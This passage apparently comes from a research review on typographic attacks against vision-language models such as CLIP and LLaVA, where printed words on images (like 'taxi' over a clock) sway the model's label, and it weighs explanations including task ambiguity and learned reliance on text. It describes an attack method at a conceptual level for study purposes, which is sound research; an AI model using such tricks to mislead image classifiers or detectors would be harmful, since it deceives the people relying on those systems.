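Choosing the written word in a typographic attack is arguably not a mistake, though all the explanations so far treat it as one. If a picture contains a clock and the word "taxi", a program that supplies only the labels "clock" and "taxi" has not specified whether to name the object or the writing. The encoder learned to match pictures with captions, so in effect it chooses the caption more likely to accompany the picture. Web captions often repeat printed words, and Lin and colleagues note that some content, such as slogans and brand logos, is itself text. By this argument, embedded text is not a spurious cue, and a larger encoder may choose "taxi" more often because it has become better at predicting captions.

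The usual reply is that people easily understand what such a task requires. McKenzie and colleagues checked this for the contest tasks by having crowd workers answer a random sample of at least 50 examples from each. The workers agreed with the task designers' labels on 98% to 100% of them. Agreement was 100% even for a task that required a model to continue a repeating pattern so that it ended "unexpectedly", although the researchers acknowledge that this word doesn't fully specify the intended ending. They required the check because someone could easily win such a contest with bad labels. If someone swapped the answers to simple true-or-false questions, for example, larger models would score worse because they knew more.

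The reply has two weaknesses when applied to images. First, the crowd workers judged written tasks, so their agreement is only indirect evidence about photographs with sticky notes. However, studies of picture-word interference suggest that people would nearly always name the clock, since a conflicting word mostly slows them down. Second, people know that a question about a photograph usually concerns the things in it. Their agreement shows that the prompt is clear to someone with that background, but a contrastive encoder receives only labels and no question.

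Ambiguity about the task doesn't explain most of the errors, because they don't mostly disappear when the prompt states the task. The printed word still usually changed CLIP's answer when the labels described a red word over a picture of the object, and the smaller LLaVA models often chose the written word even when asked explicitly about the depicted entity. Ambiguity also doesn't explain why some encoders favour the word so consistently. If the two answers were equally good, we would expect an encoder to choose each roughly half the time, but OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the word in most of the SCAM photographs.

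The objection is stronger for the AI-image detectors, because a file path or logo is partly relevant to whether an image is AI-generated. Using this evidence is not necessarily an error, though a detector may give it too much weight.

### Compatible and conflicting predictions

Most of these explanations are compatible. Reading could lower the training loss, appear late because it is difficult, and then persist because few training images contain text that conflicts with what they show. This would explain why briefly trained encoders ignore the notes, and why vulnerability then rises and levels off. No experiment has tested this combination on one family of encoders.

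The explanations disagree more clearly about the largest models and about the effect of a clearer prompt.

| Explanation | Reliance on text in the largest models | Effect of stating the task more clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lowers the loss | May fall as recognition becomes finer | No direct prediction |
| Reading is hard to learn | Levels off once models read well | No direct prediction |
| Conflicts are rare in training | Levels off, unless training includes conflicts | Small |
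| Large models judge relevance | Falls | Larger in bigger generative models |
| The task is ambiguous | Grows as models predict captions better | Removes most errors |

The decline at bigG is evidence against the idea that reliance on text keeps growing as encoders predict captions better, though it was seen at only one encoder size. For generative models, results on the SCAM photographs favour the idea that large models learn to judge whether text is relevant, but the detector study gives it little support.

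Rewording the labels in the prompt reduces errors, but many remain even when the task is clear. This pattern fits a learned tendency to rely on printed words better than it fits ambiguity alone. Still, some errors that researchers attribute to vulnerability probably come from prompts that don't make the task clear.
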